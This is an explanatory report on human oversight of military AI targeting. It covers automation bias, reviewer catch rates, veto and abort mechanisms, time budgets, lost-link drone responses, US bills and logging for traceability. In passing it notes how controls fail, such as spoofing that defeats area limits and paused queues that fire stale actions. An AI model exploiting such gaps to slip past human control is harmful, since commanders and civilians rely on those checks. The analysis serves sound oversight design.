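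A more accurate machine does not always mean fewer errors get past reviewers, because people may check it less. Suppose engineers cut the error rate from 10 to 5 percent, but reviewers relax and catch only 20 percent of errors instead of 60 percent. Before the improvement, 4 percent of nominations were wrong and got through (0.10 × 0.40). Afterwards, the figure is still 4 percent (0.05 × 0.80).

The number of target nominations matters as much as the error rate. If a new system halves the error rate but makes ten times as many nominations, reviewers face five times as many wrong ones. An army could then strike more wrong targets than before while truthfully reporting that its targeting had become more accurate.

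Reviewers also refuse some correct nominations, which the formula leaves out. If they refuse 5 percent of the 900 correct ones, they reject 45 real targets. An army that measures reviewers only by how many errors they catch would encourage them to refuse too many nominations.

### Why reviewers need more than the machine's output

Like the analyst in the earlier example who received only text, a reviewer who sees just the machine's output cannot tell right nominations from wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and all of them read "launcher, 0.87", a reviewer who refuses one in five has no way to choose which, and will refuse about 20 of the wrong ones and 180 of the right ones. That leaves about 80 wrong nominations among the 800 approved, so 10 percent of the approved targets are wrong, the same as before the review. The reviewer has caught 20 percent of the errors, but refusing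 nominations at random would catch as many.

A reviewer who sees the original picture may catch some errors, such as a shadow that the model took for a vehicle. But a good decoy launcher may fool the reviewer too, and the machine's label makes this more likely. It leads the reviewer to ask whether the shape could be a launcher, and it is easier to say yes to that than to work out what the shape is.

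Other errors don't show in the picture. If an old database lists a school as a military facility, as reportedly happened before the US strike on a girls' school in Iran, a clear photograph of that building may not reveal the mistake. Reviewers could spend 15 minutes on such a nomination and find no contradiction, because everything they can see comes from the same wrong entry. Reviewers need a different source to catch more of these errors, such as recent pictures of who uses the building.

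### Training

Governments mention training more than any other remedy. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a US-led political declaration on military AI that urges training to reduce automation bias. The West Point results are consistent with training having that effect, but the evidence is weak because the cadets differed from the public in skill, education and sex as well as in training, and took the survey three years later. A convincing test would randomly assign officers to a course and measure how many wrong nominations they catch.

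The content of training matters more than its length. The Patriot crews' training had partly taught them habits that made them less likely to question the system. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest a risk in short courses, since people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none. The study did not assign these backgrounds at random, so a short course might not have that effect, but an army should check before assuming that any training is better than none.

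### Showing uncertainty

Designers can show reviewers how unsure the machine is, for example by displaying a score or warning that the terrain differs from the training images. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often in response to a well-tested adviser as to one still in testing, while a comparable group from the public responded to both almost equally. Reviewers seem to need some training before this information affects their decisions.

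The information shown to reviewers also has to be accurate. A warning that the machine is uncertain helps if most of its errors occur when it is uncertain, but a model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar terrain. A high confidence score would then lead reviewers to check less in the cases that most need checking. Longer explanations do not necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, particularly among people who know little about AI.

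### Planted test cases

An army can measure the catch rate by planting nominations that it knows to be wrong. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Adding 50 planted cases to the 1,000 nominations would increase the reviewers' work by 5 percent. If they caught 30, the estimated catch rate would be 60 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 46 and 74 percent. A week of testing would narrow that range considerably.

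Planting errors might also raise the catch rate, because reviewers who regularly come across errors have a reason to keep looking. Lyell and Coiera's finding that people check less when an aid is constantly accurate supports this indirectly. No experiment described here tested this effect on military reviewers.

Planting errors to test reviewers has two practical difficulties. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and staff can imitate only the kinds they know about. Also, a reviewer who misses a planted error approves a strike on a false target, so the software must remove every planted case before anyone can act on it.

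### A second, independent reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when their mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose each catches half of the 100 wrong nominations. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches half of the 50 that the first missed, and 25 get through. Now suppose 50 of the wrong nominations are obvious to anyone and the other 50 cannot be recognized as wrong on that screen. Both reviewers catch the same 50, and the other 50 get through even though the army has doubled its reviewing hours.

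People can agree and all be wrong, even without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, describes a case from 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the machine-gun team to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. The snipers and gunners were separate people, but they were watching the same mountainside after 20 hours of fighting, and all expected an enemy.

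Ramos opposes letting machines make lethal decisions, but thinks software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. A person would make the first judgement and the machine would check it. The check would be useful because the machine would have different information from the person, such as the positions of friendly troops.

Independent checking has more research behind it than the other remedies. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that best reduce automation bias make people think critically about an output and verify it independently. Reviewers can, for example, record what they see in a picture before the software reveals its label. Rules can also require a source that does not depend on AI, as a House bill would for AI-generated targets, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers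 push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

Both methods take longer than clicking "approve". A second 15-minute review of all 1,000 nominations would take another 250 hours. Commanders could reserve the second review for nominations near homes, schools and hospitals, where a missed error is likely to kill civilians. But they would need maps recently checked by people to choose those cases, because a school listed in the database as a barracks would never reach the second reviewer.

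## How people can pause, refuse or stop the system

A reviewer who recognises a wrong nomination prevents harm only if the refusal reaches the system in time and takes effect. Engineers can provide ways to intervene at several points, from before a step begins until after a missile has been launched or a report sent. These methods differ most in what happens when the person does nothing, perhaps because they are busy or out of contact.

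| Mechanism | If nobody acts | Example from the launcher search |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before a step | The step does not happen | An officer approves each redirection of the second satellite |
| Veto during a countdown | The step goes ahead | An officer has two minutes to cancel the redirection |
| Abort after launch | The missile or report keeps going | Headquarters withdraws a report it has already sent |
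| Limits set in advance | The system runs until it reaches a limit | Software may redirect satellites only within the valley and only until noon |
| Automatic referral | Designers must choose | A detection that scores 0.87 waits for an analyst before it moves a satellite |
| Fallback to manual control | The automation keeps running | Schedulers choose where the satellite points |
| Planned response to a lost link | The system follows the plan | A drone holds its fire but keeps filming |

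### Approval, veto and pause

An approval button and a veto button can look the same on a screen, but the system does opposite things when nobody presses them. If the duty officer steps out, a system that needs approval leaves the satellite on its old schedule and may miss a launcher. A system with a veto carries out every redirection, including the mistaken ones. Approval therefore suits steps where a wrong action does more harm than a missed one, such as a strike. A veto is often enough for redirecting a satellite, since a mistake usually wastes only one picture.

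Pausing a system can be dangerous if the pause does not also cancel its pending actions. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the US Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. According to ARI, which draws on John Hawley's history of Patriot, this safeguard failed in the second accident when a tactical director ordered the launchers back to ready status, intending only to prepare, and the change automatically triggered an engagement.

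A satellite scheduler could fail in the same way. If an officer pauses it for an hour, 40 redirections may build up in its queue, and restarting it would point satellites at places the vehicles have already left. A safer design would empty the queue during a pause or make the officer confirm each item before it runs.

### Withdrawing a report

A crew can abort a missile in flight only if the missile can still receive commands and has somewhere harmless to go. A report is hard to withdraw because people and software copy it. If a report goes to five systems and each passes it to five more, there are 30 copies.

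Headquarters can quarantine a report by marking it as withdrawn, so that software stops using it and readers see a warning. The quarantine has to cover everything derived from the report. In the earlier example of one detection that reached the map by three routes, withdrawing only the direct copy would still leave a launcher supported by two reports. Staff also need to contact anyone who has already acted on the report, because the warning does not reverse their decisions.

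A short delay before machine-generated reports go out would give staff a chance to veto them and avoid much of this work. A two-minute delay would matter little for a weekly summary of vehicle movements, but could make a missile warning useless.

### Limits and referrals

Limits set in advance work without a radio link or quick human reactions. A commander can restrict a weapon's area, operating time, target types and number of strikes. An agency can similarly restrict which regions software may search and how many redirections it may order per hour. A cap on redirections would also slow the feedback described earlier, in which software gives more and more satellite time to the valley where it already finds launchers.

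A limit works only if the system can tell when it has reached that limit. An enemy who broadcasts false navigation signals (spoofing) can make a drone calculate that it is still inside its permitted area after it has left. A limit on target type depends on the model that identifies targets, so a bus that the model labels a launcher counts as a permitted target. Limits on time and area restrict when and where mistakes can happen but do not reveal them. They protect people best if the commander picks an area where even a mistaken strike would hit no civilians.

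Automatic referral uses two thresholds instead of one. For example, detections above 0.95 might redirect the satellite immediately, those between 0.80 and 0.95 might go to an analyst, and the software might drop the rest. The 0.87 detection would then wait for a person, but the software would still drop the shape under the net, at 0.62, without anyone seeing it. Referral also misses errors the model makes with high confidence. Designers have to decide what happens if the analyst doesn't answer. If the system goes ahead after a minute of silence, the analyst can veto the action, but the system doesn't need their approval.

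### Taking over by hand

Kelly's bill asks for "fail-safe mechanisms" that give people manual control when an enemy jams, spoofs or otherwise attacks an autonomous system, subject to the bill's usual exception for system design. Manual control is practical on a ship, where the crew sits near the controls. It is much less practical for a distant drone, because the jamming may also cut the link a pilot would need to fly it.

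Manual control also depends on skills that people may lose when software does the work. Kelly's bill would require regular checks of whether operators can still identify targets themselves. The Arms Control Association reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential military skills.

The main problem with manual fallback for a filter is volume. One analyst working by eye could view only about 0.6 percent of the million tiles in the earlier example during a shift. The satellite may also be unable to send the pictures if its radio link was built for short text records. Switching off a faulty detector can therefore leave analysts with even less information than it gave them. A useful fallback plan would list the valleys to search first and the other sensors that could cover them.

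### The time budget

Whether someone can stop a step depends on how much time is left after they have noticed the problem, thought about it and sent a command:

margin = time until effect − (link delay + noticing + judging + time for the command to take effect)

Suppose the link delay is 1 second, the officer takes 3 seconds to notice and 5 to judge, and the command takes 2 seconds to work, for a total of 11 seconds. If a missile will hit in 30 seconds, the officer has 19 seconds to spare. If it will hit in 8 seconds, the officer will be 3 seconds too late even without making a mistake.

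An officer who supervises several weapons has less time for each. Suppose six events begin together and each lasts 30 seconds. If the officer judges them one after another, the first command takes effect after 11 seconds and each later one 5 seconds after the one before. The fourth takes effect at 26 seconds and the fifth at 31, so the officer can stop only four of the six, although there would be enough time to stop any one of them alone.

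Sources disagree about how much time the Patriot crew had in the 2003 Tornado accident. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, whereas ARI puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds. With the invented values above, a minute would have left a margin of 49 seconds and ten seconds would have left none. Better training could have helped the crew if they had a minute, but probably not if they had less than ten seconds.

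Satellites usually allow more time, but a duty officer can cancel a picture only while the satellite is in contact with its ground station. If software orders a picture at 09:12 for 09:50, and the satellite's last contact before taking it ends at 09:20, the officer has eight minutes to cancel rather than 38.

Engineers can increase the margin with faster links, clearer alarms or sensors that detect a threat from further away. Giving the person less time to judge also increases the calculated margin, but makes their decision less valuable.

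### Means of stopping in US rules

Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander intends. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. In that case, a drone that has lost its link must end the engagement because it cannot get more input. The rule is most useful when a weapon runs late or strays, but it offers little protection if a drone inside the permitted area identifies a bus as a launcher with high confidence, because the drone would not detect that it had broken a constraint.

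The directive also requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Being able to switch off one function on its own matters because an officer may hesitate to stop a faulty classifier if doing so also turns off the ship's defences. One of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI calls for being able to deactivate any deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Unlike the rule on engagements, this principle also covers the satellite's detector.

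The U.S. Senate bill by Coons and Reed would turn this principle into a legal duty. Operators would have to keep the ability to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate the system. Requiring both is sensible, since an off switch is useless to someone who hasn't noticed a problem. But the bill sets no time limit for either, so a shutdown command that took ten minutes to work would satisfy the wording even if the weapon struck within one minute.

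The bill also makes an exception for some weapons that no human continuously monitors. The defence secretary would first have to find, after a review, that the weapon is safer and more reliable for its purpose than supervised alternatives. The secretary would then notify Congress's defence committees, any of which could object within 30 days. The exception removes both the duty to monitor the weapon and the duty to keep a way to deactivate it. That goes too far, because a weapon that is safe enough to leave unwatched may still malfunction and need to be switched off.

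### Five seconds to decide

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum for a necessary mission if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must act without delay. ARI wants to make human involvement the default, so that the military has to justify removing people.

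The figure comes from research on how long people need to understand a situation. ARI reports that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding, which keeps improving until about seven. One of the two studies it cites for this tested drivers in simulated automated cars. An officer may have to tell a launcher from a decoy in a grainy image, which probably takes longer than recognizing a car on the road.

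ARI's own account of Patriot also suggests that five seconds is too short. ARI argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator cannot process and override a recommendation, so the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. ARI addresses this by calling five seconds a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it. Oversight would still require training, a clear display and a command culture that encourages questions.

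A law would have to specify when the five seconds begin. If they begin when the officer starts judging the target, they match the five seconds the time budget allows for judging. If they begin when the weapon selects the target, all 11 seconds of human and technical delay have to fit into five. The law should also specify what happens when time runs out, because the officer has only a veto if the weapon fires when no one has objected.

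A fixed minimum time is easy to check, which answers the complaint that words such as "appropriate" are unenforceable. But designers may treat the minimum as a target. A system that gave every officer exactly five seconds would comply with the law even when a minute was available.

### A second source that is not AI

The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill from July, would require a commander or operator to verify any target of an autonomous or AI-enabled system with a second source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". This requirement would last for five years after the bill became law. The Pentagon would also have to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The bill exempts missile defence and other systems that intercept incoming weapons.

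A second source helps catch errors that reviewers cannot find on their own screens, such as an outdated database entry. In the launcher search, a patrol's sighting of the vehicle would be a strong check on the satellite model. But the word "exclusively" would allow much weaker checks. If an analyst wrote a report based only on the model's alert, the report would not be exclusively AI-generated, yet it would contain no new evidence. A better test would be whether the second source could have been right when the first was wrong.

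The duty to verify "any target" also seems stricter on autonomous weapons than the rest of the bill. For lethal uses, the bill calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so watching a weapon could be enough. This wording doesn't require humans to make the final decision, although Axios described the bill as ensuring that they do. A commander who sends a drone to attack any launcher in a valley has approved a type of target without verifying a particular one. Read literally, the verification rule would forbid the drone from striking launchers that nobody had checked, although Congress could argue that verifying the whole area beforehand is enough.

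After a year, the Pentagon would have to report how far the rules had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would provide rare evidence of the drawbacks of oversight. The bill doesn't require the Pentagon to report how many wrong targets the checks caught, so Congress wouldn't learn the benefits of the rules.

### Models that cannot give orders

Engineers can also prevent a model from acting by limiting what its output can do. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose that models never produce executable commands, only structured outputs. These are records with fixed fields, such as a label, a score and a coordinate. Their main concern is that a private supplier could gain influence over military decisions, but the design also gives people a clear place to intervene.

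In the launcher search, the image model would write "launcher, 0.87" and a coordinate into a record. Separate software owned by the state would check the score, the context and any restrictions on use. It could send the record to a person, try another model or reject it. Consequential actions would need approval from an authorised person or institution. Another program would turn the decision into a command only after these steps.

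This separation lets an officer block a model's influence by closing one connection, without having to find and stop every process the model has started. It would be especially useful with language-model agents, which could otherwise send orders to several satellites in succession. It would also let the military replace a faulty model without changing the approval rules.

Structured output does not by itself put a person in the loop, because a short program could read "launcher, 0.87" and redirect a satellite every time, just as if the model had sent the order. Human control depends on rules about who may turn a record into a command. Wei and Shu apply their strictest rule to "kinetic, coercive, or strategically consequential action", which leaves the military to decide whether moving a satellite qualifies.

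Their framework is conceptual, and they did not test it. They leave the question of how it performs when communications are degraded to future research. They recognise that a system that stops whenever a model is unavailable may be safe but brittle, and they ask for fallback modes so that work can continue.

### The speed argument

Military officials and writers often object that all such controls take too long. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

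1. Enemies will use weapons that detect, decide and attack at machine speed.
2. People cannot judge individual actions that quickly.
3. The side that acts more slowly loses.
4. Therefore, an army that insists on human oversight will lose wars.

The conclusion follows only if oversight means judging each action as it happens. Some defenders of autonomy reject that assumption and make a better case. In Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), Eric Wesley, a retired US Army general, and Aaron Poynton, the head of a defence technology company, argue that people can exercise their judgement in advance. In their example, a commander first sets an autonomous system's area, rules of engagement, target features, confidence thresholds and abort procedures, then sends it to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour. The system records every action.

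Wesley and Poynton ask what another person would add by clicking "approve" in the last second. That person might be under fire after 18 hours awake, with no time to check the target independently. They argue that the click could become "a ritual" that reassures the public without protecting anyone, and that if it slowed the system down, it could get Americans killed and increase civilian deaths. They add that adversaries may not accept the limits the United States sets for itself.

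Wesley and Poynton also question whether people are the safer choice. John Murray, a retired general, recalled that the army could consider a tank gunner ready for battle after the gunner correctly identified 80 percent of the vehicles on flash cards. Experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. Wesley and Poynton compare this with driverless cars, citing a study of 56.7 million miles in which Waymo's cars had fewer serious crashes than human-driver benchmarks. They acknowledge that war differs from transport, and conclude from the comparison only that people should judge a technology by its performance.

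The accuracy figures come from different tests, and neither involved an enemy hiding vehicles. Even if they held in battle, 98.8 percent might not be enough for a drone to attack without checks. Suppose the drone examines 1,000 vehicles, ten of which are launchers, and makes errors at the same rate on both kinds. It would correctly flag about ten launchers and wrongly flag about 12 other vehicles, so more than half its targets would be wrong. A gunner with 80 percent accuracy would wrongly flag 198.

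Under Wesley and Poynton's proposal, commanders could still supervise and end operations, and direct human review would be strictest in populated areas and for weapons that select people as targets. Wesley and Poynton would also ban systems whose actions nobody can predict, audit or reconstruct. A trained model's errors are hard to predict in unfamiliar terrain, so that ban could cover some of the weapons they defend.

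ARI uses the same facts to argue for more human involvement. High speed and lost communications make autonomy valuable, but they also leave people unable to catch the system's errors. ARI quotes autonomy researcher Paul Scharre, who points out that keeping a person in the loop often adds little delay. Homing missiles already steer themselves, so the person only has to authorise the target. The length of the delay and its importance vary greatly between missions.

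### Missile defence

The speed argument is strongest for a ship under missile attack. If the ship must fire within 8 seconds of detecting a missile, a crew with the reaction times given in the time budget would respond too late, even with no link delay.

The captain can decide when to turn on the automatic mode and which directions, speeds and heights count as a threat. Crew members can watch for friendly aircraft and turn the mode off when the danger has passed. Mistakes can still kill people, as they did in the Patriot accidents, so armed forces need to test these limits with friendly aircraft nearby.

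Wesley and Poynton note that the House bill exempts missile defence, and rightly argue that the exemption shows some missions don't need approval in real time. But missile defence is exempt because time is short, which doesn't justify the same freedom for a drone that can circle for 40 minutes before choosing a target.

### Jammed drones

Jamming prevents an operator from sending a command even when there is plenty of time to decide, so a commander has to choose the drone's response before the link fails. ARI considers jamming the strongest operational case for taking people out of the immediate loop, but also one where the risks of mistaken attacks and escalation are highest.

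| Response to a lost link | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | No strikes without supervision | An enemy can end the mission with a jammer |
| Hold fire and keep filming | The drone still collects evidence | A launcher may escape |
| Keep attacking within limits | Jamming does not protect the launchers | Nobody can correct a mistake |

Suppose each of 100 drones would make one strike, an enemy jams 60 of them, and 5 percent of unsupervised strikes hit the wrong object. If the jammed drones hold their fire, the army loses 60 strikes. If they keep attacking, 57 strikes hit the right object and three hit the wrong one. A commander might accept those three mistakes in an empty desert, where they would probably hit decoys, but not on a road that buses use.

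The enemy can also learn how a drone responds to jamming and exploit it. If jammed drones always go home, the enemy can protect expensive launchers with cheap jammers, and if they always keep attacking, it can jam them and put out decoys to waste their missiles. Kelly's bill would require tests under jamming, spoofing and disrupted communications before the Pentagon fields a weapon that can attack without supervision, which would help commanders learn how a drone behaves in those conditions.

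The choice is much easier for unarmed drones, which can usually keep filming and store the pictures, since an unwanted picture does little harm. Old alerts sent when the link returns are more dangerous, because a launcher moving at 18 kilometres an hour travels 7.5 kilometres in 25 minutes. The receiving software should therefore show the age of each detection and hold back any that would automatically redirect a satellite or produce a strike option.

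### Planned strikes

The speed argument is weakest when staff choose targets hours or days ahead. If they plan a strike on a building 24 hours in advance, a 15-minute review takes about 1 percent of that time and can happen while others prepare the aircraft. People can judge individual targets at that pace, so the argument's second premise does not hold.

A mobile launcher falls between these cases. Suppose it will reach a tunnel in four minutes. The values in the time budget give an officer a margin of 229 seconds, which is too short for a 15-minute review but long enough to look at a picture from another sensor or call a nearby unit. Before the mission, the commander can decide which of these checks the officer must make, and order that the launcher be allowed to escape if the check can't be finished in time.

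## What a log must record to reconstruct a decision

Suppose the commander in the launcher search orders a strike, and the vehicle turns out to be a fuel truck. Investigators then need traceability, the ability to work back from an outcome to the data, model version, settings and people that produced it. They can use only what the software stored at the time. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of compliance with the EU's AI Act, traces most logging faults to the design stage, when engineers decide what the log will contain.

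### Four kinds of record

System events are changes in the equipment or software, such as a lost radio link, a new model version or a different threshold. Investigators use them to find out whether the system was working and how people had set it up. In the fuel truck case, they might learn that an engineer had installed a new detector the night before.

A log must record the model's inputs and outputs, meaning the images given to the detector and the labels and scores it produced. With both, investigators can tell whether the model mislabeled a truck as a launcher or a person misread a correct label.

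Records of human actions cover what people had on their screens, what they opened and what they clicked. These records help establish whether anyone had a fair chance to catch an error.

A log must record the decisions people made and the reasons they gave for them. If a commander wrote "radio intercept confirms launcher", investigators can check the intercept and may find that it came from another vehicle. Without the note, they could not tell whether the commander had relied on the intercept or on the detector's score.

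Software can automatically record everything the log needs except the reasons for a decision. A written reason is a person's own account, and it is more useful if they write it before they know the outcome. The time this takes is not prohibitive. At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for the roughly 340 targets a day that US forces struck in Iran would have taken less than three hours of work a day.

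### A sample entry

This invented entry follows the 0.87 detection from the satellite to the commander.

| Field | Sample value | What investigators could not tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Detection 4417, later part of track 212 and report 38 | Whether several reports came from one picture |
| Times | First picture 09:10, second picture 09:50, report opened 10:04:10 | How old the information was when the commander used it |
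| Sensor | Optical satellite, camera tilted 24 degrees, thin cloud | Whether poor viewing conditions contributed |
| Raw image | File number and storage location | Whether the vehicle looked like a launcher |
| Model version | Detector 4.2, converted for the satellite's chip | Which model to test, and which other detections may share its fault |
| Threshold | 0.80, set by a named officer on 3 May | Who decided what to hide |
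| Output | "Missile launcher, 0.87", with coordinates | Whether the model was wrong or someone misread it |
| Rejected alternatives | "Fuel truck, 0.11" for this vehicle; a second shape at 0.62 | What the software considered and dropped |
| Tasking that followed | Radar satellite sent to the road at 09:50 instead of a wooded valley | Which place went unwatched as a result |
| Shown to the commander | Map symbol, score and report, with a link to the picture | Whether the commander could have noticed the error |
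| Viewing time | Report open for 22 seconds, picture never opened | Whether there was time for a real check |
| Action | A named commander ordered a strike at 10:04:32 | Who made the decision |
| Reason | "Radio intercept confirms launcher" | What evidence the commander relied on |

The raw image is the most important field for judging the model. Without it, a reviewer with every other field could see that the detector gave a high confidence score but not whether the detection was correct. The times matter because the vehicle was moving. The last sighting was 14 minutes old when the commander opened the report. At 18 kilometres an hour, a launcher covers 4.2 kilometres in that time, so the missile could have hit a different vehicle from the one in the image.

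A shared identifier for each detection is easy to overlook because each system can keep an orderly log without one. The detector, the tracking software and the report-writing program may each give the same vehicle a new number. Unless one identifier stays with the detection through all three, investigators have to match the logs by time and place, which is unreliable on a busy road.

The time a report was open is only an upper limit on how long the officer reviewed it. A report that was open for 15 minutes may have sat on the screen while the officer took a phone call. Records of which pictures the officer opened and enlarged are better evidence of a review. Only the display software can record these actions, so an army that buys the detector and the display from different companies has to ask for the records in both contracts.

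### Recording what the software missed

A log that contains only detections is least useful for investigating missed targets. If a launcher hidden under a camouflage net later fires on a town, investigators will want to know why it went undetected. The cause could be the detection threshold, the model or the satellite's schedule, and investigating each requires a different record.

The threshold is the easiest to investigate. The detector gave the shape a score of 0.62, so the software only has to store that number. Designers can set one threshold for the screen, such as 0.80, and a much lower one for the log, such as 0.10. Analysts would see no extra alerts, and investigators could later count how many launchers a different setting would have shown.

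A model may also fail to mark an object, which leaves no score to store. Only the original picture can reveal such a miss. A random sample of pictures is unlikely to include the one launcher that matters, so it is better to keep every picture for a limited time. Investigators can often learn from later events which picture to check. Once the launcher has fired, for example, they know its position and can find the earlier picture of it. If it fires three weeks after the picture was taken and the army deletes pictures after two, they can no longer check whether the model missed it.

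Finally, the satellite may never have photographed the place. A coverage record lists where each sensor observed, when, and in what conditions, so investigators can tell whether software found nothing in images of a valley or no sensor observed it.

### Storage and bandwidth

Storing all the video from a stream of 15 megabits per second takes 6.75 gigabytes (GB) an hour. Storing thirty one-kilobyte detection records per second takes 0.108 GB an hour, about one sixtieth as much. A compromise is to keep the detection records and 60 seconds of video around each alert. Each of these clips takes up about 113 megabytes.

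The next table applies these figures to a fleet of 100 drones that each fly 20 hours a day, with five alerts per flying hour. The army keeps its records for 180 days.

| What the army keeps | Per flying hour | Whole fleet, 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| All the video | 6.75 GB | 2,430 terabytes |
| Detection records and a minute of video per alert | 0.67 GB | 241 terabytes |
| Detection records only | 0.11 GB | 39 terabytes |

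Short clips save less storage the more often the software raises an alert. At 60 alerts an hour, one-minute clips that do not overlap add up to the whole stream. Clips also leave out anything the detector misses, such as a launcher that triggers no alert. Using the log's lower threshold to trigger clips would catch more of the doubtful cases but take more storage.

A rich military can afford to keep everything on the ground for a while. At an assumed $50 per terabyte per month, the full archive would cost about $120,000 a month, which is small compared with the cost of operating 100 drones.

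Getting the data to the ground is harder. Over a radio link of 1 megabit per second, a drone can send its detection records live, using about a quarter of the link. One 60-second video clip would take 15 minutes to send, even with the whole link. The drone can store its video on board instead, since a 40-minute flight fills only 4.5 GB. But if the enemy shoots the drone down, the army loses the video of the flight it most wants to investigate. The enemy may also recover that video, though encryption reduces this risk.

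A satellite does not come back, so investigators can see only the data it sends down. Suppose it has ten minutes of contact at 100 megabits per second, enough to send 7.5 GB. That would carry five full-quality scenes of the average size in the ship-detection study by Goudemant's team, or the small images around detections from about 200 scenes. Designers could also have the satellite store full pictures for several days, so that investigators could request one before the satellite overwrote it.

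### What the rules and proposals would require

Two US Senate bills from June 2026 would make the Pentagon keep records of how it selects targets: Kelly's bill on ultimate human responsibility and Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The table compares them with a Pentagon principle, a proposal by two robotics researchers and the EU's civilian law.

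| Rule or proposal | Main records | Does it cover the satellite's launcher detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly's bill | Target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, as far as practicable | Arguably |
| Schiff's bill | The same, plus the responsible commander | No |
| Pentagon's "traceable" principle | Documentation of methods and data sources | Yes |
| "Ethical black box" | Continuous sensor and internal data | Only if extended from robots to satellites |
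| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of events, kept for at least six months | No, if the detector is purely military |

Kelly's design requirements, including the one on records, apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". Some flexibility is reasonable, since jamming may prevent a small drone from sending its video. But judging by the storage figures, keeping scores, thresholds and model versions is nearly always practicable. A stronger clause would require every system to keep them and allow the exception only for raw video.

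Schiff's bill has no such exception. It would also require the Pentagon to identify a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and to record who that is. The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, who may not be the person who made the decision. It could be a general who never saw the report on the launcher, so investigators would still need the operators' records to find out who looked at what.

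Under the bill, three senior officials would have to verify that an autonomous weapon had "secure logging to enable traceability" before the Pentagon fielded it. Weapons that can attack only targets a person has selected would be exempt from this check, although the basic duty to keep records would still cover those that use AI to generate or recommend targets. The defence secretary would also have to stop using any existing weapon that did not comply, but the same paragraph weakens this requirement by calling for the secretary to give any justification for continuing to use it.

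For the launcher search, the exceptions in Schiff's bill matter more than its duties. Like Directive 3000.09, the bill exempts unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It also exempts systems whose sole purpose is identifying potential targets. The satellite's detector could fall under all three exceptions. The bill might then require records only from the point when a weapon receives the coordinates, after the software has dropped the second shape and joined the two sightings into one track. The exceptions do not apply to a separate duty to report each year on gaps in the infrastructure for traceability and forensics, so Congress might learn that the detector's logs were inadequate without having required better ones.

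Kelly's bill may cover the detector, because it has no exception for unarmed platforms and applies to any "artificial intelligence capability", a term it leaves undefined. But both bills require only records that are good enough for a "post-engagement review", and a missed launcher leads to no engagement. A contractor could record every strike in detail without recording any detections below the threshold.

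Both bills would also create a central repository of incidents. Kelly's would include near misses and cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. A wrong target nomination that a reviewer rejected could therefore count as an incident. The Pentagon could then compare the errors that people caught with those they missed. Kelly wants the Pentagon to follow the model of aviation safety reporting, in which pilots and crews report mistakes before those mistakes cause a crash.

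The Arms Control Association says the Senate committee's June draft of the defence bill would require records of "target selection data and logic". Its description does not mention records of operators' actions. If the final law left those records out, investigators could learn what the machine proposed but not how long anyone looked at the proposal.

The Pentagon's "traceable" principle calls for auditable methods and data sources, documentation, and staff who understand the technology. It mostly concerns how engineers build a system. A programme could document its training data thoroughly, and its staff might still be unable to establish what the commander saw at a given moment. Schiff's bill would have the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer turn the department's five AI principles into "concrete, testable requirements". One test of traceability might be whether staff can retrieve,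 within an hour, the picture, model version and threshold behind any recent strike.

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal state. Continuous recording is useful for reconstructing missed detections because it stores data even when the robot registers no problem. The proposal is harder to apply to the launcher search, where the relevant data is spread across two satellites, a ground station and a headquarters. Each would need its own recorder, with shared identifiers and synchronised clocks.

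The EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk civilian systems are a useful comparison. Driouich and colleagues, who work at the travel-technology company Amadeus, turned these rules into a list of faults. A log fails if it omits required types of event, is kept for less than six months, is compiled by hand, records only samples, or lacks a link to the model version. The researchers expect each entry to identify the system, time, input, output, operator and any risk flags. These fields cover about half of the sample entry, leaving out the rejected alternatives and what the operator saw and for how long.

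The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Logs for these systems must include the input data that led to a match. They need not include images in which the system failed to recognise someone, so a police force could meet the minimum without keeping them.

### Written reasoning as a record

Neither Senate bill defines "decision logic". For the if-then software in older air-defence systems, it could mean the rule that fired. For a trained image model, the closest equivalent is the model version, settings and scores. Many language models generate written reasoning before their answer, which looks more like an explanation. A contractor might store that text and present it as the decision logic.

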